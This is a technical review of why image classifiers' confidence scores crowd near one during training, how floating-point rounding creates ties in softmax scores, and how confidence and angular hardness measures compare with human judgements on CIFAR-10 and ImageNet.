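On validation images, which the network did not train on, the loss more than doubled while the error rate fell. In *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) give an exact account of how this can happen by splitting the change in loss into a part from the direction of the logits and a part from their scale. Only the change in direction can alter a prediction. Increasing the scale lowers the loss on correctly classified images and eventually raises it on misclassified ones. In the CIFAR-10 run, if the misclassified images accounted for all of the final validation loss, their average loss would be about 13. This is equivalent to a confidence of around two in a million in the true class, so the network would be extremely certain of its remaining mistakes.

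In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) directly measured how training pushes a network to scale up its weights. They trained small networks without weight decay on tasks such as addition modulo 113, then compared each update with the direction that only enlarges the existing weights. Soon after training accuracy reached 100%, the updates aligned with that direction, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers. These networks can memorise their training data easily, so the alignment may be weaker in a large image classifier that still makes training errors.

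### Feature norms and angles on ImageNet

The order of the confidence scores depends partly on which images end up with the longest feature vectors, and none of these theorems predicts which images those will be.

*Angular Visual Hardness* tracked feature norm and AVH separately while training AlexNet, VGG-19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 on ImageNet for 90 epochs. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, fell tenfold every 30 epochs. The paper measured both quantities on validation images, which it divided into five groups by the share of annotators who had selected each image for its class, from under a fifth to over four fifths.

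The average feature norm rose slowly at first, then climbed steeply after the first cut in the learning rate. AVH levelled off early. In AlexNet and VGG-19 it fell sharply and then rose slightly, while in ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 it dipped a little and soon flattened. Average AVH differed clearly between the groups in all four networks, even early in training. Average norm clearly separated the groups only in AlexNet and VGG-19, the two networks without shortcut connections.

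The paper conjectures that training has two phases. At first, training mainly improves the angles of the feature vectors, because lengthening them does little good while many images are still on the wrong side of the boundary. Once an easy image is on the right side, lengthening its vector is a simple way to reduce the loss. Hard images stay on the wrong side, where a longer vector would increase the loss, so their vectors should lengthen less.

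The curves fit the first part of this account better than the second. If hard images could not gain length, their norms should have lagged behind those of easy images in every network, but the groups had nearly equal norms in ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. This is evidence against the conjecture but doesn't refute it, because human selection frequency is only a rough guide to which images a network gets wrong.

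The norms began to rise sharply just after a scheduled cut in the learning rate, which may have caused the change by itself. Repeating the training with the cut at a different epoch would help show whether it did.

Accuracy kept rising after AVH flattened. Longer feature vectors alone can't change which class wins, so some angles or class-weight lengths must still have been changing. A turn of a degree or two can change the winning class for an image near the boundary but barely affect an average over thousands of images.

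### How early the scores crowd

Confidence scores can start to crowd near one well before training ends. In *Selective Output Smoothing Regularization*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2021) trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs. By epoch 50, more than 10,000 of the 50,000 training images had a true-class confidence above 0.99. They concluded that at least a fifth of the training set contributed very little during the remaining 250 epochs.

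The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct class's logit is −0.01 at a confidence of 0.99 and −0.7 at 0.3, so 10,000 images at 0.99 have about the same total slope as 140 images at 0.3. But larger logits reduce the loss on all of the confident images, so their small slopes can add up and push the logits higher.

The images that passed the threshold early also tended to be simpler, as measured by the variety of grey levels in a black-and-white copy. This is a crude measure of difficulty, but the result suggests that the time at which an image reaches 0.99 may show differences in difficulty that the final score doesn't.

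Logits also grow during training for inputs unlike anything in the training set. Wei and colleagues tracked the average length of the logit vector as a network trained on CIFAR-10, and found that it increased both for CIFAR-10 images and for photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. The training loss did not include house numbers, but the network processes them with the same growing weights.

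### When growth makes confidence worse

*No Free Efficiency* (2026) argues that margins can keep growing after training error reaches zero without damaging calibration. It attributes the damage, when it occurs, to confidence that rises without a matching rise in accuracy. Confidence near one is justified on the training set, where the network is always right, but can be too high on new images.

In *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026), small networks trained on CIFAR-10 became well calibrated on their training images as the margins grew, but calibration on test images did not reliably improve and sometimes worsened. The optimiser Muon, which evens out the sizes of different components of each update, produced unusually large training margins, with almost no calibration error on training images and severe overconfidence on test images. The loss favours larger margins,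 but the optimiser affects how much they grow in a given number of steps.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, prove a sharper result for linear classifiers. They consider data with partly random labels, so the correct probabilities are well below one, but with enough input features for the classifier to fit every training label. Stopping at the right moment gives probabilities that approach the correct ones as the training set grows, whereas training to the limit leaves a persistent calibration error. The right moment depends on the unknown true weights, so the theorem establishes that a good stopping point exists but does not provide a way to find it.

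### Taking length out of the loss

Wei and colleagues proposed a direct remedy, logit normalisation. During training, it divides each logit vector by its length and by a constant τ before applying softmax. Every logit vector then has length 1/τ, so the network can lower its loss only by changing the vector's direction. With their default of τ = 0.04 for CIFAR-10, the length is 25 and the margin can reach about 24, so training can still produce very high confidence.

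At test time, Wei and colleagues computed confidence from the unnormalised logits. They mainly tested whether low confidence could identify unfamiliar images. They set a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary test images and counted how many unfamiliar images also passed, averaging over six collections.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images accepted, ordinary loss | Unfamiliar images accepted, logit normalisation |
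|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.5% | 15.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.8% | 58.5% |

Accuracy on ordinary images stayed about the same, but the benefit was uneven. For the network trained on CIFAR-100, the share of Places365 scene photographs that were accepted fell only from 81.1% to 80.2%. These results concern unfamiliar images, so they do not show that confidence became better at ranking hard and easy images within the familiar classes.

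Regmi, Panthi and colleagues (2023) found in *T2FNorm* that logit normalisation can also interfere with other scores. One such score, DICE, uses only the most important weights in the last layer. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, DICE accepted 34.5% of unfamiliar images on average after ordinary training and 55.3% after logit normalisation. With their alternative, which normalises the feature vector, DICE accepted 20.1%. When ordinary top-class confidence was used as the score, the two methods were almost level, at 22.9% for logit normalisation and 21.0% for feature normalisation.

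T2FNorm normalises features during training but not when it scores an image for unfamiliarity. Training brings the feature vectors of familiar images close to a fixed length, while those of unfamiliar images tend to be shorter, so the raw length helps to tell them apart.

### Label smoothing, weight decay and other brakes

Label smoothing takes a small share ε of the target from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all the classes. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the correct class has a target of 0.91 and each of the others has 0.01. The gradient for the correct logit is now p − 0.91, which is zero at a confidence of 0.91, or a margin of 2.3. At a confidence of 0.99 the gradient is +0.08, so training lowers the logit instead of raising it. Training therefore stops increasing the margin at a finite value, even if the network makes no mistakes.

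Label smoothing sets the same target confidence for every training image, whether people find the image obvious or ambiguous. It therefore reduces crowding near one by drawing scores towards another shared value, and its effect on the ranking of errors must be measured separately.

Unlimited training could erase the differences between training images in the same class, whether the loss is cross-entropy or label smoothing. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) discusses neural collapse, a late stage of training in which the feature vectors of all the training images in a class converge on one point. In an idealised model, the best solutions for both losses place each class's feature vectors at a single point. All the training images in a class would then have the same confidence and angular visual hardness (AVH), so neither score could rank them.

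Weight decay acts on the weights instead of the labels, shrinking them slightly at every step. For plain gradient descent this is equivalent to adding a penalty proportional to their squared length. Consider a classifier with a single weight equal to its margin, trained on one example with the loss

log(1 + exp(−m)) + (λ/2)m²

The best margin m is the one at which the cross-entropy falls as fast as the penalty rises, so 1/(1 + exp(m)) = λm. With λ = 0.005, this margin is about 3.9 and the confidence is 0.98. With λ = 0.0005, the margin is about 5.8 and the confidence is 0.997. Weight decay therefore limits confidence, but the limit can be close enough to one for considerable crowding. In the CIFAR-10 run that Wei and colleagues tracked, the logits grew despite a weight decay of 0.0005.

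Prieto and colleagues describe the same balance in their arithmetic networks. At first, scaling up the weights reduces the classification loss by more than it increases the penalty. Later it no longer does, and only updates that change the direction of the weights continue to help. Barron and colleagues likewise found that margins levelled off with weight decay and kept growing without it, though the level also depended on an optimiser setting. Early stopping has a related effect. For a broad class of problems that includes logistic regression, Wu and colleagues prove that stopping early and penalising the squared length of the weights lead to similar solutions, within 45 degrees in direction and a factor of about 3.4 in length.

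Another approach is to ensure that training always includes some uncertain cases. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) trains a classifier to refine its answer over several steps, using the same weights throughout and scoring the early guesses too. Some images are still ambiguous at the early steps, and very large logits would make the penalty for wrong guesses there extremely high. The best logit scale is therefore finite, for the same reason that one mistake in ten examples limited the margin to 2.2.

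Unlike cross-entropy, squared error penalises logits that overshoot their target. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) compared the two losses in predictive-coding networks, which adjust their internal activity to reduce local prediction errors. Logit vectors had an average length of 11.5 with cross-entropy, about 15 times the 0.78 with squared error. Yet softmax confidence ranked errors with an AUROC of 0.842 under cross-entropy and 0.836 under squared error, averaged over ten runs of each. In these networks, much larger logits barely changed how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones.

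## Ties created by numerical rounding

Once a margin is large enough, ordinary software rounds the confidence to exactly 1, so all inputs beyond that point get the same score. In an accurate classifier, these ties can hide most of the ranking, although it can usually still be recovered from the logits.

### Why a large margin disappears

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the point. With four significant decimal digits, a computer could store 0.00001234 in full but would round 1.00001234 to 1.000. Stored numbers are therefore much closer together near zero than near one. In the usual 32-bit format, which can store values as small as 10⁻³⁸, the next number after 1 is about 1.00000012.

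Top-class confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the margin. When m is large, exp(−m) is tiny. The computer can store it accurately but may lose it when adding it to 1. If exp(−m) is less than half the gap between 1 and the next larger number the format can represent, the sum rounds to 1 and the confidence becomes exactly 1. Barron and colleagues give the thresholds for three formats, and the same calculation gives the threshold for fp16.

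| Format | Gap just above 1 | Confidence becomes 1 above a margin of |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 (16 bits, wide range) | 0.0078 | 5.5 |
| fp16 (16 bits, finer steps) | 0.00098 | 7.6 |
| 32-bit | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 16.6 |
| 64-bit | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 36.7 |

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, put the 32-bit threshold at about 16, because they use the whole gap instead of half of it. *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) ran automated tests that fed random logits to the softmax in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. The tests found the fault at logits of 0 and 37, whose difference is close to the 64-bit threshold.

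Margins of 18 and 30 tie in 32-bit arithmetic and separate in 64-bit. A margin of 40 is too large for both.

| Margin | exp(−m) | Confidence, 32-bit | Confidence, 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 0.99999998 |
| 30 | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1 | 0.9999999999999 |
| 40 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 | 1 |

Some ties also occur below the threshold, because the sum can take only discrete values. In 32-bit arithmetic, all margins between about 15.5 and 16.6 give the same confidence, 0.99999988. Counting only the scores that equal exactly 1 therefore slightly understates the number of ties.

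Standard software subtracts the largest logit from all the logits before exponentiating them, since the exponential of anything above about 88 is too big for the 32-bit format. Prieto and colleagues point out that this does not prevent the rounding. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (2019) finds that the subtraction doesn't make the results less accurate. These findings are compatible because an accurate score can still tie with other scores. At a margin of 18, the nearest 32-bit number to the true confidence is 1, so even a flawless calculation would produce the tie if it had to return a 32-bit probability.

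Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) noted in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* that further growth in the top logit no longer changes the confidence once it has rounded to one.

### The same classifier at three precisions

A 2023 benchmark of methods for catching image classifiers' mistakes measured how much rounding harms the ranking of errors. Its developers had stored logits in 16 bits instead of 32 to save disk space, and noticed that confidence became much worse at ranking errors. Rounding was still common when they went back to 32 bits. They then compared the three precisions using the same classifier and test images.

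The benchmark used small convolutional networks and a larger vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches and was pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC of top-class confidence for ranking errors in some combinations.

| Classifier and images | Accuracy | Scores rounded to 1 at 32 bits | AUROC, 16 bits | AUROC, 32 bits | AUROC, 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
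| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 98.8% | 81.8% | 0.693 | 0.859 | 0.949 |
| Transformer, ImageNet groups | 97.9% | 52.6% | 0.727 | 0.889 | 0.944 |
| Transformer, house numbers | 97.3% | 47.2% | 0.688 | 0.836 | 0.881 |
| Transformer, medical images | 98.0% | 14.5% | 0.886 | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| Transformer, wildlife cameras | 62.1% | 14.9% | 0.760 | 0.804 | 0.804 |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 1.5% | 0.920 | 0.937 | 0.937 |
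| Small network, house numbers | 96.1% | 17.3% | 0.896 | 0.928 | 0.929 |

On CIFAR-10, moving from 32 to 64 bits raised the transformer's AUROC from 0.859 to 0.949, while the small network's stayed at about 0.937. Anyone comparing the two at the default 32 bits would therefore have wrongly concluded that the small network's confidence was better at ranking its own errors.

The ties also prevent a user from picking out the transformer's most confident half of CIFAR-10 from its 32-bit scores, because 82% of the images share the top score. If the other 18% all had different scores, the Spearman correlation between the rounded and unrounded confidences would be only about 0.67. Rounding this severe could also noticeably distort a correlation between the scores and human judgements.

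### Why accurate classifiers lose more

A network that makes very few mistakes on its training set can reach larger margins, so more of its test images cross the threshold too.

Ties between two correct predictions do not affect AUROC, which is why the small network lost just 0.001 on house numbers even though 17% of its scores had rounded to one. The loss comes from wrong predictions that also round to one. In the transformer's CIFAR-10 results, each such error ties with about 82% of the correct predictions, and each of those pairs counts as half correct, even if the error's original score was lower than nearly all of the others. For these ties to lower the AUROC by 0.09, at least about a fifth of the transformer's errors must have rounded to one.

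Accuracy is only a rough guide to how much is lost to rounding. The transformer was 98% accurate on medical images, but relatively few of its confidence scores rounded to one, and 32-bit precision was enough. The transformer and the small networks also differ in design and prior training, so we can't attribute the difference in their results to accuracy alone.

### Ties in search results

Search systems that run in 16-bit arithmetic to save time and memory have the same fault. Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, tested five models that score how relevant a document is to a query. One of them, Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, applies softmax to two logits. In bf16, scores just below one come in steps of 0.0039, so for one query the best documents all scored 1.0, and a large group behind them scored 0.9961. When the final softmax ran in 32 bits,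 the top five scores became 0.99948, 0.99933, 0.99929, 0.99920 and 0.99914. The highest corresponds to a margin of only 7.6 between the two logits, far too small for the score to round to one in 32-bit arithmetic.

Yang and colleagues then calculated how much the order within ties could change the model's results. They used nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten. The best and worst orders differed by 25.6 points with bf16 scoring and by 1.1 points with 32-bit scoring. On MRR@10, which depends on the position of the first relevant document, the difference was 38.0 points with bf16 and 1.2 with 32-bit.

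The ties reversed a comparison between two models. With bf16 scoring, Qwen3-Reranker seemed to beat a rival by 75.0 to 74.5 on nDCG@10. But its software had broken ties by the documents' order in the dataset, which tended to list relevant documents first. Averaged over all possible orders within the ties, its score was 68.4, below the rival's 74.2. With 32-bit scoring, the rival still led, but only by 74.3 to 73.4.

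Rounding had very little effect on the full order of longer document lists. In a test on ten datasets with 1,000 candidates per query, the average Spearman correlation between the bf16 and fully 32-bit rankings was already 0.999. Most candidates were probably irrelevant and had low scores, where floating-point values are more closely spaced. Rounding mainly affected the top of the list, which is the part searchers look at. A classifier's confidence scores are distributed the opposite way, with most near one.

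### Where margins settle

Rounding to 32 bits causes few problems for a classifier whose margins stay below 16. Barron and colleagues found a simple rule for how large margins become in small networks trained on arithmetic tasks, such as adding two numbers modulo 31. They used weight decay and AdamW, a version of the optimiser Adam. Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its size plus a small constant, ε, which prevents division by zero.

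As long as a gradient is much larger than ε, the division gives a step of about the same size however small the gradient is. The margin therefore keeps climbing even though the slope of the loss shrinks in proportion to exp(−m). When the gradient falls well below ε, the steps start to shrink as well, and weight decay can balance them. The margin settles roughly where exp(−m) equals ε:

m ≈ log(1/ε)

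Barron and colleagues tested the rule with a corrected version of the loss that avoids the rounding, and compared it with the standard version.

| ε | Predicted margin | Final margin, corrected loss | Final margin, standard loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ (default) | 18.4 | 17.9 | 13.0 |
| 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | 27.4 | 15.1 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 36.8 | 36.8 | 12.7 |

All these runs used 32-bit arithmetic. The default value of ε puts the predicted margin just above the 32-bit threshold of 16.6, so with the standard loss, rounding takes effect before the network's margins settle. The loss and the gradient for the correct logit round to zero, but the gradients for the other logits do not. Sudden spikes in the loss then pull the margins back down. In similar experiments, Liu and colleagues removed the spikes by converting only the logits and the loss calculation to 64 bits.

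Rounding during training therefore changes the margins a network learns, and recalculating its scores later cannot undo that. But the rule assumes the network has learned every training example, and Barron and colleagues describe margins this large as uncommon in standard large-scale training. Such margins can still be the norm elsewhere, since most of the transformer's CIFAR-10 margins were above 16.6.

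### Recovering the order

The remedies for these ties don't all restore the same order. Suppose input A's top logit is 18 above a single rival, and input B's is 23.5 above each of 100 rivals, with any other logits too low to matter. Measured against all its rivals combined, B's margin is 23.5 − log 100 = 18.9, compared with 18 for A, so B should rank slightly higher.

| Score | Input A | Input B | More confident |
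|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence p, 32-bit | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Margin, 32-bit | 18.0 | 18.9 | B |
| log(1 − p), computed from the margin | −18.0 | −18.9 | B |
| Confidence, 64-bit | 0.999999985 | 0.999999994 | B |
| Confidence at temperature 2, 32-bit | 0.99988 | 0.99921 | A |

Ranking by margin restores the original order for almost every pair of inputs if the software computes the margin from the logits, not from the rounded confidence, and leaves the top class out of the sum of exponentials. Margins between 16 and 32 are spaced about two millionths apart in 32-bit arithmetic, so very few of them tie.

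Ranking by log(1 − p) reverses the order, so the most confident inputs come lowest. Its numerically stable form is −m − log(1 + exp(−m)). The second term still rounds to zero at large margins, but the first term still distinguishes the inputs.

Another option is log p, which loss functions already use, but the standard version has the same fault because it computes the same sum. For logits of 9, −9 and −9, Barron and colleagues found that two widely used libraries returned zero, when the correct value is about −3 × 10⁻⁸. Their replacement uses log1p, which computes log(1 + x) without first adding x to 1. The replacement keeps inputs distinct up to a margin of about 88. Converting the result to a 32-bit probability would bring the ties back.

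Converting the logits to 64 bits before softmax also restores the order, up to the threshold of 36.7. After this conversion, 1.9% of the transformer's CIFAR-10 scores were still exactly 1. Converting the probabilities after softmax doesn't break the ties. Neither conversion can restore digits that the network dropped earlier, which is why Yang and colleagues still found a few ties after moving the final step to 32 bits.

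Different 16-bit logits can give the same 32-bit score in models that turn a single logit into a score with the formula 1/(1 + exp(−z)). For example, the bf16 format can store logits of 18 and 30 exactly, and both give a 32-bit score of 1. Yang and colleagues also argue that 32 bits are always enough to prevent such ties, but their proof shows only that the gap between two scores can't be too large. Ruling out ties requires showing that the gap can't be too small. The scores in their example were low enough for this not to matter.

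The benchmark's developers recommend either 64-bit logits or a temperature applied before softmax. However, a temperature can put examples in the wrong order whenever there are more than two classes. Dividing the logits by 2, for example, separates A and B but reverses their correct order. A temperature that is too low also leaves some ties in place.

None of these remedies can improve the order that the network itself produced. The transformer's 64-bit scores had no measurable rounding on the wildlife photographs, but they still put about one in five pairs of one right and one wrong prediction in the wrong order. On house numbers, where rounding affected only 0.3% of the 64-bit scores, about one pair in eight was in the wrong order.

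## Image classifiers compared with human judgements

Higher precision can restore a classifier's own ranking of its inputs, but people may rank the same inputs differently. Researchers have compared the two rankings on photographs, mostly using two large collections of human judgements. Confidence agrees weakly with the human judgements in both collections, and scores based on angles agree somewhat better.

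### Two ways of asking people

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, measured how often people selected an image as belonging to a given class, which they called its selection frequency, while building a new ImageNet test set. Paid workers saw a grid of 48 images for one class, with a definition of the class and a link to its Wikipedia page. Their task was to select every image that belonged to the class, regardless of clutter or obstructions, but to skip drawings and paintings. Each grid included at least six images from the original validation set, three from the target class and three from a similar one. At least ten workers saw each grid. They judged at least 20 original validation images per class, and the average selection frequency of these images was 0.71.

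Peterson and colleagues built CIFAR-10H by collecting about 51 human judgements for each CIFAR-10 test image. Participants saw one image surrounded by the ten class names and clicked on one name as quickly and accurately as they could, with no time limit. Each of the 2,571 participants labelled 200 images, 20 from each class. An obvious image appeared every 20 trials as an attention check, and the researchers excluded 14 participants who scored below 75% on these checks from the final analysis.

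Selection frequency measures whether people accept a proposed label, while CIFAR-10H measures which of ten labels they choose. Workers asked about a photograph of a desk with a lamp and a mug on it might therefore accept all three labels. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) compared selection frequency with accuracy class by class and found that ResNet-50 does badly on some classes that people readily accept. It suggests that images containing several objects may be the reason. A low selection frequency can also reflect the workers' background. *Angular Visual Hardness* gives the example of a photograph of an Indian bridegroom, which workers from India would recognise more easily than workers from elsewhere.

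### Noise from small groups of annotators

If 70% of all workers would select an image, the selection frequency measured from ten workers has a standard deviation of 0.14, so values of 0.6 and 0.8 are both common. With 51 judgements, the standard deviation is 0.06.

This noise limits how well any score can match the human data. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the effects of noise with a simple distribution of true selection frequencies that has an average of 0.6. Under that distribution, the share of variance in the measured frequencies that reflects real differences between images is n/(n + 5), where n is the number of workers per image. A perfect predictor could reach a linear correlation of at most the square root of that share, which is 0.82 with ten workers and 0.94 with forty. The real distribution has a different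 shape, so these limits are only a rough guide.

Engstrom and colleagues also measured the frequencies again with 40 workers per image. The average for the original validation images rose from 71% to 85.2%. The new study also changed the set-up, for instance by admitting only workers with good records, so some of the earlier disagreement may have come from careless answers. Extra workers alone would not raise the average, because noise largely cancels out over thousands of images.

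Recht and colleagues chose the images in the new test set, ImageNetV2, to match the original ones in measured selection frequency, but in the second measurement the new images averaged only 80.7%. Some had passed the first time because noise had raised their measured frequency. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that this accounts for 8.1 points of the 11.7-point drop in classifier accuracy on the new set. The bias is reversed for images already in ImageNet. Earlier annotators had selected those images often, so a low new measurement is more likely to be an underestimate.

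Average selection frequency over many images predicts how well networks perform. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new test set from the same pool of photographs.

| Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy from the original validation set |
|---|---|
| 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| 0.93 | +2.1 points |

People and networks therefore agree to some extent about which groups of images are hard. Ranking individual images by confidence is a more demanding test.

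### Angular visual hardness on ImageNet

*Angular Visual Hardness* compared selection frequency with AVH, true-class confidence and feature norm on 29,987 validation images. AVH divides the angle to the correct class by the sum of the angles to all classes. The table gives the absolute value of each Spearman correlation.

| Network | AVH | True-class confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.339 | 0.325 |
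| VGG-19 | 0.349 | 0.335 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.360 | 0.325 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.367 | 0.329 |

For feature norm, the main comparison gives only the ResNet-50 figure reported earlier, 0.0017.

In ResNet-50, AVH accounts for about 13% of the variation in the human ranks and confidence for about 11%. The paper's values for Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, imply that AVH puts roughly 63 in 100 pairs of images in the same order as the workers do, and confidence 62, ignoring ties. Noise in the human data lowers the measured agreement. If the ceiling of 0.82 applied, the linear correlation with unlimited workers would rise from 0.385 to about 0.47 for AVH and from 0.341 to about 0.42 for confidence. Both would still be moderate, and the gap between them would barely change.

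AVH's lead is 0.014 in AlexNet and VGG-19 but 0.035 or more in the other two networks. The paper attributes this difference to AVH matching people more closely in better models. Another possible explanation is that AVH leaves out the feature norm. The norm clearly varied with selection frequency only in AlexNet and VGG-19, so leaving it out lost more information about human difficulty in those two networks. Four networks are too few to decide between these explanations.

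### Divided people, certain networks

A plot of ResNet-50's true-class confidence against selection frequency is densest where both are high. But many images that only about half the workers selected got a true-class confidence close to either one or zero. Crowding near one can't explain why images with the same selection frequency get such different confidences.

Some of these images may have divided the workers only by chance. If 80% of all workers would select an image, there is a 12% chance that six or fewer in a group of ten will. The workers and the network also had different tasks. People may disagree about whether an ornate chair counts as a throne, while the network only has to assign "throne" a much higher probability than the other 999 classes. High confidence is reasonable in that case, even though it is a poor guide to human agreement.

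### How far the AVH result can be trusted

To test the gap in ResNet-50, the paper converted the two correlations into values with a roughly normal sampling error, 0.377 and 0.337, and divided their difference by the error expected for two independent samples. This gave Z = 4.85, far more than chance would produce. However, both correlations came from the same images, and AVH and confidence share the same angles, so an unusual sample would tend to move both correlations in the same direction. Treating them as independent therefore probably makes the gap look less certain than it is. If AVH and confidence correlated at 0.9 with each other, a test that allowed for the overlap would raise AlexNet's Z from 1.9 to about 5.8.

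Another kind of dependence weakens the evidence for AVH. The sample has about 30 images per class, and they share a class name and a weight vector, so it contains less independent information than its size suggests. The Z of 6.2 listed for DenseNet-121 also seems to be a copying error. It matches ResNet-50's result for linear correlation, but the reported correlations give about 5.3. None of this is likely to overturn AVH's lead in the two newer networks. With nearly 30,000 images, though, even a very small difference can be statistically significant.

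The result for feature norm is weaker evidence because the norms were rescaled within each class. If one class had norms from 10 to 20 and another from 30 to 40, rescaling would put both on the same scale and remove any link between the second class's larger norms and human agreement.

The norm figures are also suspiciously small. The paper divided the images into five bins by selection frequency and recalculated the correlations within each bin.

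| Selection frequency | Images | AVH | True-class confidence | Feature norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 837 | 0.228 | 0.192 | 0.0013 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 2,732 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.0007 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 6,541 | 0.124 | 0.102 | 0.0005 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 11,066 | 0.103 | 0.078 | 0.0004 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 8,811 | 0.094 | 0.056 | 0.0003 |

Two unrelated quantities measured on 837 images would typically correlate at about 0.03 by chance, more than twenty times the figure in the table. Unrelated quantities would almost never give values this close to zero in all five bins, so the norm column may not contain ordinary Spearman correlations.

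According to the paper's text, the correlation with AVH weakens as images get harder, but its table shows the opposite, with the strongest correlation among the images that people selected least often. Neither pattern means much, because each bin is only 0.2 wide and the noise in a single image's frequency can have a standard deviation of 0.14. With ten workers, the top bin holds at most three different frequencies. Correlations within bins would be low even for a score that matched people well across the whole range.

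*Angular Visual Hardness* also limits its claim to natural images. Small deliberate changes to an image's pixels can make its AVH much worse while people see no difference.

### Angular Gap

In *Angular Gap*, Peng, Islam and Tu (2022) object that irrelevant classes dilute AVH. For a photograph of a tabby cat, the sum of angles includes those to the goldfish and sailboat classes, which have little to do with how hard the cat is to recognise.

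The objection applies to the earlier toy network, where the cat photograph had an AVH of 0.141 and the truck vector was 116.6 degrees away. Moving the truck vector to 90 degrees would raise AVH to 0.165 and make the photograph count as harder, although dog would still be the only serious rival. With 1,000 classes, the main problem is instead that AVH depends almost entirely on the angle to the correct class. If the angles average about 90 degrees, they sum to about 90,000, so moving the strongest rival from 80 degrees to 40 would change AVH by only 0.04%.

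Angular Gap uses only the correct class and its closest rival:

Angular Gap = cos θ(correct class) − largest cos θ among the other classes

A large value means an easy image, and a negative value means the feature vector points more closely towards a wrong class. The value for the cat photograph is cos 26.6° − cos 45° = 0.187, wherever the truck vector points. Peng and colleagues trained their networks with feature vectors of a fixed length, so that the loss depended only on angles. They also tried two corrections after training. Global calibration multiplies every cosine by the same learned number, and the other correction uses a separate number for each class.

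These scores were compared with the share of people who chose the correct label in CIFAR-10H and with selection frequency on ImageNetV2. The probability margin in the table is the probability of the correct class minus the largest probability of any other class. C-score measures how reliably a network classifies an image, and prediction depth measures how early in its layers it does so.

| Score | Uses the correct label | Spearman, CIFAR-10H | Spearman, ImageNetV2 |
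|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class confidence | no | 0.266 | 0.273 |
| Top-class confidence, temperature scaling | no | 0.273 | – |
| Probability margin | yes | 0.279 | 0.275 |
| Probability margin, temperature scaling | yes | 0.283 | 0.293 |
| Prediction depth | no | 0.290 | 0.308 |
| C-score | yes | 0.316 | – |
| AVH | yes | 0.368 | – |
| AVH, global calibration | yes | 0.376 | 0.377 |
| Angular Gap | yes | 0.378 | – |
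| Angular Gap, global calibration | yes | 0.382 | 0.379 |
| Angular Gap, class-by-class calibration | yes | 0.384 | 0.382 |

Removing the irrelevant classes made little difference. Angular Gap scored only 0.010 higher than AVH on CIFAR-10H without calibration and 0.002 higher on ImageNetV2 with global calibration. Some of the small improvements are also doubtful. Multiplying every cosine by a positive constant doesn't change how Angular Gap ranks images, so the rise from 0.378 to 0.382 must have another cause, such as differences between training runs.

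The larger gap is between the angular scores and confidence. Using the correct label seems to explain little of the difference between 0.266 and 0.368. AVH uses the label and top-class confidence does not, which gives AVH an advantage on confident mistakes, but the probability margin also uses the label and reached only 0.279 on CIFAR-10H.

Training may explain more of the difference between the scores. Peng and colleagues report a calibration error of 11.3% for both top-class confidence and the probability margin, but 8.2% for both AVH and Angular Gap. Calibration error depends on a network's probabilities, so the different values suggest that the softmax scores came from an ordinary network and the angular scores from one trained with fixed-length features. If so, the two sets of results differ in the network used as well as the score.

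A fairer test would calculate true-class confidence in the fixed-length network, where each logit is 30 times a cosine. When one rival is well ahead of the others, the margin of the correct class is close to 30 times the Angular Gap, so true-class confidence should rank images in almost the same order. Peng and colleagues' table doesn't include this test, so their results can't establish that angles are a better measure than softmax confidence, since the training method may have improved both.

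The table also has at least one unreliable entry. It lists a correlation of 0.260 on both datasets for forgetting events, the number of times a network unlearns an image during training. The p-value listed for ImageNetV2 is 0.048, but a correlation of that size across 10,000 images would have a p-value far below 0.001.

### Human uncertainty in newer studies

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have again examined the link between model and human uncertainty, but those described here did not test AVH. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, measured both kinds of uncertainty with entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one class and highest when it is spread evenly. Entropy can be calculated without knowing the correct label. They calculated human entropy from the share of annotators who chose each class.

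The researchers used CIFAR-10H, CIFAR-N and ImageNet-16H. CIFAR-N is another set of human labels for CIFAR images, and ImageNet-16H has 4,800 images in 16 classes with added visual noise. Both have only about four to six judgements per image. The researchers also trained networks on the share of people who chose each class, instead of a single label per image. The table gives linear correlations.

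| Human data | Single labels | Shares of human answers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-N | 0.003 | 0.09 |
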